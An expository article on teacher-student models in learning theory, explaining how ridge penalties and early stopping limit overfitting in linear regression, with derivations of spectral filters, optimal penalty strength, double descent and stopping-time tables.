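# Teacher-student models of learning: what solvable cases show about explicit penalties, early stopping and generalisation

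## Teachers, students and the two ways to limit overfitting

A teacher-student model is a mathematical model of learning from examples in which the analyst knows the rule that produces the labels. This rule, called the teacher, labels the training examples, and a second model, the student, adjusts its parameters until its outputs come close to those labels. Training uses only the labelled examples, but the analyst also knows the teacher's parameters and can therefore calculate how well the trained student will do on examples outside the training set.

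Physicists, statisticians and machine-learning researchers use teacher-student models to study overfitting, among other things. A student overfits when it fits accidental features of its training set, such as errors in the labels, and does worse on new data as a result. One common remedy is an explicit penalty, which adds a term to the training objective that grows as the parameters move away from a reference point, usually zero. Another is early stopping, which ends training before the training error reaches its minimum. It is not obvious when either remedy helps, or whether early stopping just has the same effect as a penalty, but teacher-student models are simple enough for researchers to answer these questions by calculation.

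The textbook *Statistical Mechanics of Learning*, by Engel and Van den Broeck, opens with the problem of deciding which of two ten-digit binary numbers is larger. The student is a perceptron, the simplest neural network, which multiplies each of the 20 input digits by a weight, adds up the products and outputs the sign of the sum. The teacher is a perceptron with weights that solve the problem perfectly (powers of two, positive for the first number and negative for the second). Engel and Van den Broeck started the student from random weights and corrected it after each mistake until it classified every training example correctly. Since they knew the rule, they could test the student on all 2²⁰ possible inputs, about a million. The student was wrong half the time before training, but its error was already small after a few hundred examples.

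### Why a known teacher makes the error computable

The most exact answers come from linear models. Each input x is a list of d numbers. The teacher is a list of d weights, w*, and the label of an input is y = x·w* + z, where z is label noise, a random error with mean zero and variance σ². For n training examples together, y = Xw* + z, where X is a table with n rows and d columns whose entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance 1. The student is another list of weights, w, and its training loss is (1/2n)‖Xw − y‖², where ‖·‖² means the sum of the squared entries.

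On a new example the student's prediction misses the label by x·(w* − w) + z. Square this and average over new inputs and new noise. The cross terms vanish, because the input entries are independent of each other and of the noise, and what remains is

test error = ‖w − w*‖² + σ².

No student can remove the σ², since the noise on a new label is unpredictable. The other term, the excess risk, is the squared distance between student and teacher. Karpel and Soudry (2026), in *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, use the same reduction and measure performance by that distance alone. Nobody has such a formula for real data. The error on new data is an average over every possible example, and, as *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) points out, that average can't be computed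 when the distribution of examples is unknown or complicated. An analyst who invents both the inputs and the teacher knows the distribution because they chose it.

The results also depend on the sample ratio α = n/d, the number of examples per weight. When α is below 1, the student has more weights than examples and can generally fit every label exactly, including the noise, but when α is above 1 it usually cannot. Fitting every label exactly is called interpolation.

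### Where the framework came from

Statistical physics derives the bulk properties of a material from the behaviour of its many interacting parts. In the 1980s physicists began to apply this approach to neural networks, treating the weights like atoms and the training loss like energy. An early question was how many randomly labelled patterns a perceptron can fit, which is called its storage capacity. Random labels follow no rule, so the perceptron's error on new data is meaningless. If a second perceptron supplies the labels instead, the first has a rule to learn. *Online Learning for the Random Feature Model in the Student-Teacher Framework* (2023) credits this step to the physicists Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida, in their 1989 paper "Three unfinished works on the optimal storage capacity of networks".

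Others took up the teacher-student approach at once. *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* (1989) examines a perceptron that infers a rule from noisy examples set by a reference perceptron. It considers whether randomness in training can improve performance on new examples, an early version of the question of whether to stop short of a perfect fit. In *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (1992), Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby treated both rules that the student's architecture can reproduce exactly and rules that it cannot. By 1993 there was enough work for Watkin, Rau and Biehl to write a long review. The perceptron, which Engel and Van den Broeck call the "hydrogen atom" of the field, was the standard test case.

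*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) describes how the approach has since been revived for deep networks. Some of this work studies limits in which the networks become solvable, such as when they are so wide that their internal features barely change in training. Newer methods track the features as they change.

A teacher-student model assumes nearly everything about where data come from, whereas traditional statistics tries to assume as little as possible. Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015) acknowledge this in *Statistical physics of inference* and defend the choice as a physicist's habit of studying an abstract model that one can solve, then using it to reason about cases that one cannot. That seems a fair defence as long as somebody checks that the reasoning holds in those cases.

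### Why the teacher is random

A result about one fixed teacher covers only one task, so theorists usually draw the teacher's weights at random from some distribution and average the student's error over the draws to describe a class of tasks. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, draw each weight from a normal distribution centred on zero and call the resulting teacher a stand-in for "some task of interest".

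The distribution has two parts with different meanings. Its average, the mean teacher, which we can write w̄, is what the tasks have in common, and so what someone could know before seeing any data from the task at hand. The teacher variance is the scatter of individual teachers around w̄. No prior knowledge supplies it; the student has to learn it from examples. Let r² be the average of ‖w* − w̄‖², spread evenly over the d directions. If the student starts at w0, its average excess risk before training is

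‖w̄ − w0‖² + r².

Starting at the mean teacher removes the first term and leaves the second for the data to reduce.

*Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues, 2026) gives user preferences and fraud patterns as examples of rules that change over time. Each period then has its own teacher, and w̄ is the part that persists between periods. *Learning-to-Learn Stochastic Gradient Descent with Biased Regularization* (2019) compares a penalty centred on zero with one centred on the best common reference point for a family of tasks. Its error bounds are clearly better for the common point when each task has few examples and the variance of the task weights is much smaller than their average squared size, that is, when ‖w̄‖² is large compared with r². Using the usual penalty towards zero therefore means either guessing that the mean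 teacher is zero or accepting that it is unknown.

Spreading r² evenly over all directions is a further, convenient assumption. *Meta-Learning with Generalized Ridge Regression* (2024) treats the case where teachers vary more in some directions than in others. In that case, the shared mean is relatively easy to learn from a set of related tasks, and learning the pattern of variation as well improves predictions on new tasks.

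### Two filters

The explicit penalty used here is the ridge penalty. The student minimises

(1/2n)‖Xw − y‖² + (λ/2)‖w − w0‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the pull towards w0. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares, and with a very large λ the weights hardly leave w0. Weight decay, the habit of shrinking all weights slightly at each training step, amounts to the same penalty with w0 = 0 when the training method is plain gradient descent.

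Gradient descent moves the weights repeatedly by a small step against the slope of the loss. As the steps become infinitely small it turns into a smooth motion, gradient flow:

dw/dt = −(1/n)Xᵀ(Xw − y), starting from w0.

Training time t is the step size multiplied by the number of steps, and early stopping means choosing a finite t. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, trace early stopping to 1974 work on ill-posed linear problems in applied mathematics, and find it in neural-network training by 1989.

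Both methods are easier to understand one direction at a time. The matrix XᵀX/n has d perpendicular eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue s of each, which we call the strength of that direction, is the average squared size of the training inputs along it. Let a be the student's weight along one such direction, a0 its starting value and b the teacher's weight. The slope of the training loss along the direction is s(a − m), where m is the least-squares value, the one that fits the training labels best. This value equals b plus an error caused by the label noise. The variance of that error is σ²/(ns), so m is less reliable in weaker directions.

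For ridge, the slope of the loss and the slope of the penalty must cancel:

s(a − m) + λ(a − a0) = 0, which gives a = a0 + [s/(s + λ)]·(m − a0).

For gradient flow, da/dt = −s(a − m), so the gap to m shrinks exponentially:

a = a0 + [1 − exp(−ts)]·(m − a0).

With both ridge and early stopping, the student moves a fraction of the way from its starting point to the least-squares solution in each direction. That fraction, the spectral filter, is s/(s + λ) for ridge and 1 − exp(−ts) for early stopping, where s is the strength of the direction. With λ = 0.1, ridge recovers 91 per cent of the least-squares solution at strength 1, 50 per cent at 0.1 and 9 per cent at 0.01. Early stopping at t = 10 is broadly similar, recovering practically all of it at strength 1, 63 per cent at 0.1 and 10 per cent at 0.01.

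The filter matters because of how the error splits. Averaged over the label noise, the squared error along one direction is

(1 − f)²(a0 − b)² + f²σ²/(ns),

and the excess risk is the sum of this over all d directions. The first term is the part of the teacher that the student has not yet picked up. The second is noise that it has fitted. Raising f shrinks one and enlarges the other, and the exchange is worst where s is small. With 1,000 examples and σ² = 1, the fully fitted noise contributes 0.001 in a direction of strength 1 and 0.1 in a direction of strength 0.01. Both filters hold back most in the weak directions, which is where holding back is cheapest.

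The training inputs do not vary in a direction with s = 0, so both filters are zero there and the student stays at a0 however long training lasts. *Generalization Toy Models*, a blog post with worked calculations, isolates this effect by leaving out label noise. With fewer examples than weights, training to the end removes the error in every direction that the data cover and leaves, on average, a share 1 − α of the initial squared distance ‖w0 − w*‖². Simulations with 1,000 weights and 700 examples agreed with the calculation that 30 per cent of the initial error remains after unlimited training. Only a better starting point or more data would reduce this remaining error.

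### How the strengths spread out

The inputs have variance 1 in every direction, so one might expect every s to be close to 1. With a finite sample they are not. Some directions look strong and others weak by chance, and when d is comparable to n the scatter is large. The Marchenko-Pastur law, a 1967 result in the theory of random matrices, gives its exact shape when n and d both grow without limit at a fixed ratio α. The density of strengths is

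ρ(s) = (α/2πs)·√[(s₊ − s)(s − s₋)], for s between s₋ and s₊, where s± = (1 ± 1/√α)².

If α is below 1, a further share 1 − α of the directions has strength exactly zero.

With 100 examples per weight, the strengths lie between 0.81 and 1.21, so the expectation that they are close to 1 is about right. With four examples per weight, they range from 0.25 to 2.25. With one example per weight (α = 1), they range from 0 to 4, and many are tiny. With one example for every four weights, three quarters of the directions have zero strength, but the rest have strengths between 1 and 9, well away from zero. Label noise is therefore most troublesome at α = 1, where many directions are weak but not zero.

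The law lets a theorist replace the sum over d directions with an average over ρ(s), so the answer no longer depends on the particular data set. Karpel and colleagues require only that the input entries be independent, with mean zero, a common variance and a finite moment of order slightly above four, so the inputs need not be Gaussian. Scaling conventions vary between papers. Advani and Saxe give their inputs variance 1/d and do not divide by n, so their eigenvalues equal α times the s used here. Karpel and colleagues multiply the penalty by d and do not divide the loss by n, so their λ has to be divided by α to match.

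### Fresh examples and a fixed training set

In the derivation above, the student trains on the same n examples throughout, so the label noise and the wrong target m it produces do not change.

Suppose instead that every training step uses a new example and then discards it. The slope of the loss on one example is x(x·w − y), and its average over new inputs and new noise is exactly w − w*. A step against the slope therefore moves the weights, on average, directly towards the teacher. Each label is still noisy, but the noise differs every time and does not accumulate into a false target. With small steps, further training can only lower the test error. Larger steps leave the weights fluctuating around the teacher, which reduces accuracy but is a separate problem from overtraining, a rise in test error as training goes on. Advani and Saxe conclude that overtraining is impossible with fresh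 examples and occurs only when training on a fixed set.

Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, updates the weights after one example or a small batch, so it can look like learning from a stream of fresh examples. But it typically makes many passes through the same data, and from the second pass on, the weights already depend on the noise in the labels being reused. Advani and Saxe therefore take the analysis of a fixed training set as a reasonable description of stochastic gradient descent when the step size is small and the examples recur often. Coolen and Mace had earlier extended the solvable theory of layered networks to noisy teachers and recycled data, and obtained reliable predictions of how the training error and the error on new data change over time.

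## Ridge regression on one noisy linear teacher

A stronger ridge penalty makes the student fit less label noise but leaves more of the teacher unlearned. In the simplest teacher-student model, one can calculate the best penalty strength λ exactly. The inputs have equal variance in every direction, and a single teacher w* lies at squared distance r² from w0, the point the penalty pulls the student towards. If w0 is the mean teacher, the average of r² over teachers is their total variance, as before.

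### The best penalty

Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, wanted to explain why weight decay had improved neural networks in simulations. They took a linear student and a teacher that makes random errors, and wrote down the error one direction at a time. With the ridge filter s/(s + λ), the average squared error along a direction of strength s is

[λ²(a0 − b)² + sσ²/n] / (s + λ)²,

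where a0 is the weight at the reference point and b the teacher's weight. The slope of this error as λ grows is

2s[λ(a0 − b)² − σ²/n] / (s + λ)³.

The error therefore falls until λ reaches σ²/[n(a0 − b)²], then rises. The position of this minimum depends on n, the noise and the teacher's distance along that direction. Krogh and Hertz found it remarkable that the strength s has no effect on it.

A single λ has to serve all d directions, however, and (a0 − b)² differs between them. Krogh and Hertz dealt with this by averaging over random teachers. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, showed that one can keep the teacher fixed if the inputs are Gaussian. Gaussian inputs with equal variance look the same from every angle, so the eigenvectors of a random training set point in random directions. Any teacher's squared distance from w0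 then spreads evenly over them on average, with r²/d for each. Putting r²/d in place of (a0 − b)² gives

λ* = σ²d/(nr²) = σ²/(αr²).

The best penalty, λ*, increases with label noise and decreases with the number of examples and the teacher's distance from the reference point. The error falls as λ increases from zero to λ*, so in this model some penalty beats none whenever the labels contain any noise.

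The formulas of Krogh and Hertz and of Nakkiran and colleagues do not contain α because both papers sum the squared training errors instead of averaging them over the n examples. With a sum, the best penalty stays the same as n grows, but it has less influence relative to the data.

Any positive weight decay also slowly erases the student's initial weights in the directions with s = 0, where an unpenalised student keeps them for ever. An extremely small decay therefore selects the smallest of the weight vectors that fit the training set perfectly, and Krogh and Hertz note that this is the best choice on average.

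They also tried weight decay on a network with about 8,400 weights that learned to pronounce English words from their spelling. They trained it on 400 to 5,000 words and tested it on 1,000 others. A decay of 0.00008 clearly reduced the squared error, and reduced the share of wrong phonemes by less. The theory covers such a network only near a good solution, where the output changes almost linearly with the weights, so the experiment is encouraging but doesn't test the formula for λ*.

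### The same penalty from Bayes' rule

One can also arrive at λ* by treating the reference point as a prior belief. Suppose that each of the teacher's weights comes from a normal distribution whose mean is the matching entry of w0 and whose variance is r²/d, and that the label noise is normal with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the probability of a weight vector w after seeing the training set is proportional to

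exp(−‖y − Xw‖²/2σ²) · exp(−d‖w − w0‖²/2r²).

Taking the negative logarithm and multiplying by σ²/n gives the ridge objective with λ = σ²d/(nr²), which is λ* again. The ridge solution is therefore the most probable teacher. The distribution of possible teachers given the data is normal, so its peak is also its average, which is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. Under these assumptions, no other method can do better on average. *Implicit vs. Explicit Regularization for High-Dimensional Gradient Descent* (Stark and Steinberger, 2025) accordingly uses tuned ridge as the benchmark for other training methods.

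In each direction the student has two independent estimates of the teacher's weight. One is the prior guess a0, with variance r²/d, and the other is the least-squares value m, with error variance σ²/(ns), where s is the strength of the direction. The best way to combine them is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, which puts a weight of s/(s + λ*) on m, with λ* = σ²d/(nr²). With r² = 1, σ² = 0.2 and one example per weight, λ* is 0.2. The weight on m is then 83 per cent in a direction of strength 1, 33 per cent at strength 0.1 and 5 per cent at strength 0.01. The same λ* works in every direction because the prior variance is the same in all of them.

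### Double descent

Putting λ* back into the error along one direction leaves (σ²/n)/(s + λ*). Summed over all directions,

excess risk = (σ²/α)·m,

where m now stands for the average of 1/(s + λ*) over the d directions. When n and d are both large, the Marchenko-Pastur law determines this average, and m is the positive solution of

(λ/α)m² + (1 − 1/α + λ)m − 1 = 0, with λ = λ*.

For r² = 1, σ² = 0.2 and α = 1 the equation is 0.2m² + 0.2m − 1 = 0. Its positive solution is m = 1.79, and the excess risk is 0.2 × 1.79 = 0.36.

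Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, derived the exact error for teachers with independent random weights of equal variance, and their λ* remains the best penalty even when the inputs are correlated. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, obtained it for a fixed teacher and equal-variance inputs that need not be Gaussian. They also give the error without any penalty, when the student takes the least-squares solution closest to w0. In the notation used here it is

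(1 − α)r² + σ²α/(1 − α) for α below 1, and σ²/(α − 1) for α above 1.

The table uses r² = 1 and σ² = 0.2, a noise level that Krogh and Hertz had already chosen for their own plot.

| Examples per weight (α) | Excess risk without a penalty | Best penalty λ* | Excess risk with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
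| 1 | infinite | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Without a penalty, the error falls at first as data arrive, then climbs to a peak at one example per weight, and then falls again. This pattern is called double descent, a name Belkin and colleagues introduced in 2018 for similar curves they found when they enlarged neural networks and random forests. In this example, the error rises between α = 0.55 and α = 1. Between 0.8 and 1.2 examples per weight, the trained student has a higher excess risk than an untrained student at w0, whose excess risk is 1.

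The peak at α = 1 comes from the weak directions, which are so common there that the average of 1/s is infinite, making the fitted noise infinite too. When α is above or below 1, the average of 1/s over the directions that the data cover is finite.

Read from bottom to top, the table also shows the effect of adding weights to the student while the training set stays fixed. Past the peak, the student has more and more ways to fit every label. Hastie and colleagues explain that it can spread the fit over more, smaller weights, which makes the fitted noise less harmful. Meanwhile, the examples reveal a shrinking part of the teacher. When the inputs have equal variance and the student can represent the teacher exactly, the lowest unpenalised error always occurs where examples outnumber weights.

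With the best penalty, λ*, the peak disappears. The average error along any direction is (σ²/n)/(s + λ*), which is at most σ²/(nλ*) = r²/d, the average error in that direction before training. Training therefore doesn't increase the average error in any direction, however weak.

Nakkiran and colleagues proved the stronger result that, with the best penalty, an extra example never raises the expected error for any fixed teacher, noise level, n and d, if the inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. The error is a sum over directions of terms σ²/(ns + dσ²/r²), where ns is the total squared size of the training inputs along a direction and dσ²/r² does not depend on n. When these totals are listed in order of size, adding an example can increase them but cannot reduce any of them, so every term in the sum shrinks or stays the same. The theorem also holds for a penalty that is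 too strong, provided that its strength stays fixed when the training errors are summed rather than averaged.

The condition on the inputs matters, as the same paper shows with a student with only two weights. In 98 per cent of examples the input activates the first weight and the label is always 1. In the other 2 per cent it activates the second weight and the label is +20 or −20 at random. The first weight needs almost no penalty and the second needs a very strong one, but they must share one λ. The expected test error with the best λ rises from about 8.16 with one example to 8.18 with two. The increase is tiny, and the noise is unusual because it depends on the input, but the example rules out a general theorem.

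For Gaussian inputs of unequal variance, they conjectured but did not prove that more data never hurt a tuned ridge student. Patil and Du (2023) showed in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization* that, for large n and d, the tuned student's error improves steadily with more data. Tuning is essential, since *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) proves that ridge without the best penalty generally does not improve steadily, even with equal-variance inputs.

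A rough estimate of σ² and r² is enough to set the penalty, because getting the penalty wrong by a factor of two hardly matters. In the example above, at α = 1, halving or doubling the best penalty raises the excess risk only from 0.36 to 0.38. A penalty ten times too strong gives 0.59, and one ten times too weak gives 0.68. At a hundredth of the best value, the peak returns, with an excess risk of 2.2.

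Nakkiran and colleagues also looked for the same effect outside the linear model, training five-layer image classifiers of different widths on CIFAR-100, a standard set of images in 100 classes. With little or no weight decay, the test error showed double descent as width increased. With the best weight decay for each width, the error mostly fell. No single weight decay was best for all widths, so the error could still peak if the weight decay were fixed while the width changed.

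### Noise, unseen inputs and tuning in practice

The gain from the penalty depends on the noise as well as on α. Dobriban and Wager distinguish three cases when the teacher's signal is strong compared with the noise. Suppose the noise variance in the example falls a hundredfold, from 0.2 to 0.002. At two examples per weight, the excess risk of the tuned student drops nearly in proportion, from 0.15 to 0.002, and ordinary least squares does almost as well. At half an example per weight, it drops only from 0.62 to 0.50, because half of the teacher lies in directions that the data do not cover. At exactly one example per weight, it drops from 0.36 to 0.04, roughly in proportion to the square root of the noise variance. Cleaner labels therefore reduce the excess risk by the largest factor when the student has more examples than weights.

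The noise variance σ² should include more than label errors. If the teacher also uses inputs that the student cannot see, and these are independent of the ones it can see, Hastie and colleagues show that the missing part acts on the student exactly like extra noise. Adding inputs then has a benefit absent from the basic model, because the student can learn some of what was noise. When they let the student see more of the teacher as it grew, the student with a tuned penalty did best with roughly as many weights as examples. The unpenalised student does worst at that size, so advice about how large to make a model can reverse depending on whether one tunes the penalty.

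These formulas describe the limit of large n and d, but they work well at moderate sizes. Dobriban and Wager found that they closely matched simulation results averaged over many runs, even with as few as 20 training examples.

In practice, nobody knows σ² or r². The usual solution is cross-validation, which fits the student with several values of λ and keeps the one that does best on held-out examples. Hastie and colleagues prove that leaving out one example at a time finds a penalty as good as λ* when n and d are large. Stark and Steinberger instead estimate σ² and r² from the training data and insert them into the formula for λ*, which takes less computation. They assume that the teacher doesn't align with the directions in which the inputs vary most or least. If the teacher does align with the directions in which they vary most, the best penalty can be zero or negative.

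### A teacher with a non-zero mean

The formulas above depend on the teacher only through its distance from the reference point w0. If the teacher comes from a distribution with mean w̄ and total variance r², then ‖w̄ − w0‖² + r² replaces r² in each of them. This sum is ‖w̄‖² + r² for a penalty towards zero and r² for a penalty towards w̄.

With a squared mean of 1, a total variance of 1 and σ² = 0.2 as before, and one example per weight, the best penalty towards zero has strength 0.1 and gives an excess risk of 0.54, while the best penalty towards the mean has strength 0.2 and gives 0.36. Knowing the mean justifies a stronger penalty because the teacher is probably closer to the mean than to zero.

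The advantage shrinks as the amount of data grows. At half an example per weight the two risks are 1.15 and 0.62, and at two examples per weight they are 0.17 and 0.15. With plenty of data the student learns the mean from the examples, so the choice of reference point hardly matters. The error bounds in *Learning-to-Learn Stochastic Gradient Descent with Biased Regularization* are consistent with this, and the exact risks also give the size of the gain.

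An approximate mean is also useful. If the reference point lies at squared distance 0.25 from w̄, the excess risk at α = 1 is 0.41, compared with 0.36 for the exact mean and 0.54 for zero. In this model, shrinking towards any point closer to w̄ than zero is gives a lower risk than shrinking towards zero, provided that λ is tuned for that point. A bad guess with a strong penalty could give a higher risk than no penalty.

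*A Distribution-Dependent Analysis of Meta-Learning* (Konobeev, Kuzborskij and Szepesvári, 2020) considers Gaussian teachers with mean w̄ and any covariance matrix Σ. The best estimate is again a ridge solution pulled towards w̄, but the penalty weights each direction by the inverse of the teachers' variance there, so the pull is strongest where teachers differ least. The paper also proves that when only w̄ is unknown, any prediction method amounts to guessing w̄ and then applying this formula. The accuracy of the guess depends on the earlier tasks available, and with only one teacher and no other knowledge, there is no basis for a guess.

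### The shape of the teacher's distribution

The excess risk of ridge depends on the teacher only through its squared distance from w0. Ridge therefore has the same excess risk on two teachers at the same distance, even if one has thousands of small weights and the other has three large ones. However, this difference affects whether ridge is the right method.

Advani and Ganguli (2016), in *Statistical Mechanics of High-Dimensional Inference*, studied which combination of loss and penalty is best when the teacher's weights and the noise come from given distributions. Tuned ridge is the best possible method if and only if both distributions are Gaussian. For other distributions with the same variances, ridge has the same error as in the Gaussian case, but a different method may do better. In that sense, a Gaussian teacher with Gaussian noise is the hardest problem at a given signal-to-noise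 ratio. Dobriban and Wager describe ridge as a linear Bayes estimator for random weights of equal variance. Among methods whose estimate is a linear function of the labels, ridge is the best whatever the shape of the distribution, so any improvement requires a non-linear method.

Sparse teachers, in which most weights are exactly zero, are the best-known case. The usual method for them, the lasso, replaces the squared penalty with the sum of the absolute values of the weights. In a problem with one weight, a squared penalty of strength 0.5 shrinks an estimate of 3 to 2 and an estimate of 0.1 to 0.07. An absolute-value penalty of the same strength reduces the size of each estimate by 0.5, stopping at zero, so 3 becomes 2.5 and 0.1 becomes 0. It keeps most of a large weight and removes small values that are probably noise, which suits a teacher whose weights are either large or zero.

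The difference can be very large when data are scarce. With noiseless labels and half as many examples as weights, ridge leaves half of the initial squared distance to any teacher, sparse or not. Advani and Ganguli point out that the absolute-value penalty can recover a sparse teacher accurately with fewer examples than weights, a result known as compressed sensing. Sparsity depends on the choice of coordinates, though. After a rotation, the same teacher generally has no zero weights, so the absolute-value penalty loses its advantage, while ridge is unaffected.

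Advani and Ganguli show that for other distributions, choosing the most probable weights given the data, as ridge does in the Gaussian case, is not generally the best method when n and d are comparable. The average of the possible teachers still has the smallest expected error, but it often takes too much computation. Advani and Ganguli therefore derived the best loss and penalty among those that can be minimised efficiently, for noise and weight distributions whose log-probability is concave, such as the normal distribution. In some cases their method needs up to 20 per cent less data than choosing the most probable weights to reach the same accuracy, a much smaller gain than sparsity can offer.

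Whether real tasks involve many small weights or a few large ones is an empirical question. Dobriban and Wager studied teachers with many small weights because ridge-type methods had worked well on problems such as classifying documents by their word counts, where inputs far outnumber examples. They also cite a comparison of prediction algorithms in bioinformatics in which ridge regression did better than the lasso.

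## Early stopping on the same linear teacher

In the running example (r² = 1, σ² = 0.2, one example per weight), tuned ridge has an excess risk of 0.36, while an unpenalised student trained to convergence has infinite excess risk. Early stopping uses no penalty and instead ends training at some time t. In the linear model, the best stopping time gives an excess risk within a few per cent of tuned ridge's, but almost never equal to it.

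### The error over training time

Under gradient flow, the student has recovered a fraction 1 − exp(−ts) of the least-squares solution by time t in a direction of strength s. If the teachers' squared distance from the starting point spreads evenly over the d directions, the average squared error along this one is

(r²/d)·exp(−2ts) + (σ²/ns)·[1 − exp(−ts)]².

Advani and Saxe (with Haim Sompolinsky as a third author in the 2020 journal version) build their analysis on this formula. The first term, the signal term, starts at r²/d and decays to zero. The second, the noise term, starts at zero and grows towards σ²/(ns).

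The student needs a time of about 1/s to learn a direction of strength s, and the noise it ends up with there is proportional to 1/s. It therefore learns the weak directions last and overfits them most. Suppose the error along each direction is 1 before training. At strength 1, the error falls to 0.17 at t = 1.8 and then rises slowly to 0.20. At strength 0.01, it falls only to 0.95, at t = 4.9, then rises to 8 by t = 100 and eventually to 20. A student that stops at t = 5 has most of the possible gain in the strong direction and has lost nothing in the weak one.

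Neither term changes in the directions without data, which Advani and Saxe call a frozen subspace. These directions add a fixed amount to the error but cannot cause overtraining.

Adding up all the directions with the Marchenko-Pastur law gives the excess risk at any time. The table continues the running example.

| Examples per weight (α) | t = 1 | Best stopping time | t = 10 | t = 100 | Unlimited training | Tuned ridge |
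|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.630 | 0.626 (t = 1.4) | 0.691 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.622 |
| 1 | 0.437 | 0.368 (t = 3.1) | 0.450 | 1.264 | infinite | 0.358 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.154 (t = 4.8) | 0.170 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.148 |

Overtraining is mild at half an example per weight and at two. The weakest direction that the data cover has a strength of 0.17 in the first case and 0.09 in the second, so the noise term soon levels off. At one example per weight, the strengths extend down to zero. However long training lasts, there are still weaker directions in which the student is only beginning to fit noise, and the error grows roughly with the square root of time. By t = 100 the student does worse than it did before training.

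Advani and Saxe checked the theory at the same three ratios and noise level by simulating students with 300 weights. The average of 20 runs followed the predicted curves closely.

The training error can't be used to decide when to stop, because it falls throughout training. It is also a poor guide to how noisy the labels are. Advani and Saxe calculate that the time needed to reach a given small training error grows only with the logarithm of the noise variance. They suggest that this may help explain why neural networks can memorise randomly labelled data after only slightly longer training.

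### The starting point does the work of the penalty's centre

A ridge penalty pulls the weights towards a reference point that the analyst chooses. Early stopping has no such term, but a student that stops early has had little time to move from its starting point w0, so w0 plays the role of the reference point. In the formula above, r² is therefore the squared distance from the teacher to w0, instead of to the reference point as it was for ridge.

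*Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (Paik, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the correspondence for any smooth convex training loss, not just least squares, provided the steps are not too large. The training loss at time t, plus a ridge penalty of strength 1/(2t) centred on w0, is at most the minimum over all weights of the training loss plus the same kind of penalty with strength 2/t. So the stopped student has a low training loss for its distance from the start, even though training includes no explicit penalty on that distance. If the best-fitting weights form a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat set, gradient descent run forever converges to the point of that set nearest to w0.

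Neural networks usually start from random weights. If these are independent of the teacher, with mean zero and total squared size q², the average squared distance to the teacher increases from r² to r² + q². If the random weights are as large as the teacher, the squared distance doubles, here from 1 to 2. With the best stopping time in each case, the excess risk then rises from 0.63 to 1.15 at half an example per weight, from 0.37 to 0.56 at one, and from 0.15 to 0.18 at two.

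The damage fades with more data. For nearly clean labels, Advani and Saxe find that the excess risk is proportional to the squared distance when there are fewer examples than weights, proportional to the distance itself when the numbers are equal, and unaffected by the distance when there are more examples than weights. With fewer examples than weights, a share 1 − α of the directions stays frozen at random starting values. At α = 1, the student has to stop before its starting weights have fully decayed. Advani and Saxe therefore recommend starting large models with small weights and stopping early.

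Knowing the mean teacher also helps early stopping. If the teachers have a mean of squared size 1 and a total variance of 1, a student initialised at zero starts at an average squared distance of 2 from its teacher, and one initialised at the mean starts at an average squared distance of 1. Starting at the mean therefore lowers the excess risk at one example per weight from 0.56 to 0.37, without any penalty. Moving ridge's reference point from zero to the mean gave nearly the same improvement.

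Weight decay, by contrast, gradually erases the starting weights, even in directions without data. Long training with it therefore removes the harm done by large random starting weights, but also the benefit of a good start. A penalty preserves the mean teacher as prior knowledge only if it is centred there.

Stark and Steinberger remark that, even without a penalty, the starting weights lose their influence on predictions after long training. This is true when the data cover every direction, but not when there are fewer examples than weights, because training then leaves part of the starting weights unchanged, and that part still affects the student's predictions on new inputs.

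### Why one stopping time cannot copy the best penalty

The best ridge student moves a fraction s/(s + λ*) of the way to the least-squares solution in each direction, where λ* = σ²/(αr²) is the best penalty. For a stopped student to move equally far, its remaining gap exp(−ts) has to equal λ*/(s + λ*). Solving for the time gives

t(s) = ln(1 + s/λ*)/s.

The ideal stopping time depends on a direction's strength, s. With λ* = 0.2, as in the case with one example per weight, it is 1.2 for a direction of strength 2, 1.8 for strength 1 and 3.5 for strength 0.2, and it approaches 1/λ* = 5 for very weak directions. But gradient flow has to stop in all directions at once, and the best compromise is 3.1. Stopping then overtrains the strong directions and undertrains the weak ones. At strength 1 the student has recovered 95 per cent of the least-squares solution, where 83 per cent would be best, and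 at strength 0.2 it has recovered 46 per cent, where 50 per cent would be best.

Another way to see the mismatch is to ask which penalty would have produced the stopped student. Setting 1 − exp(−ts) equal to s/(s + q) and solving for q gives

q(s) = s/[exp(ts) − 1],

a formula that Ali and colleagues derived. In weak directions q is close to 1/t, and in strong ones it is almost zero. At t = 3.1 it is 0.32 for strength 0.01, 0.23 for strength 0.2, 0.05 for strength 1 and 0.004 for strength 2, whereas the best penalty is 0.2 throughout.

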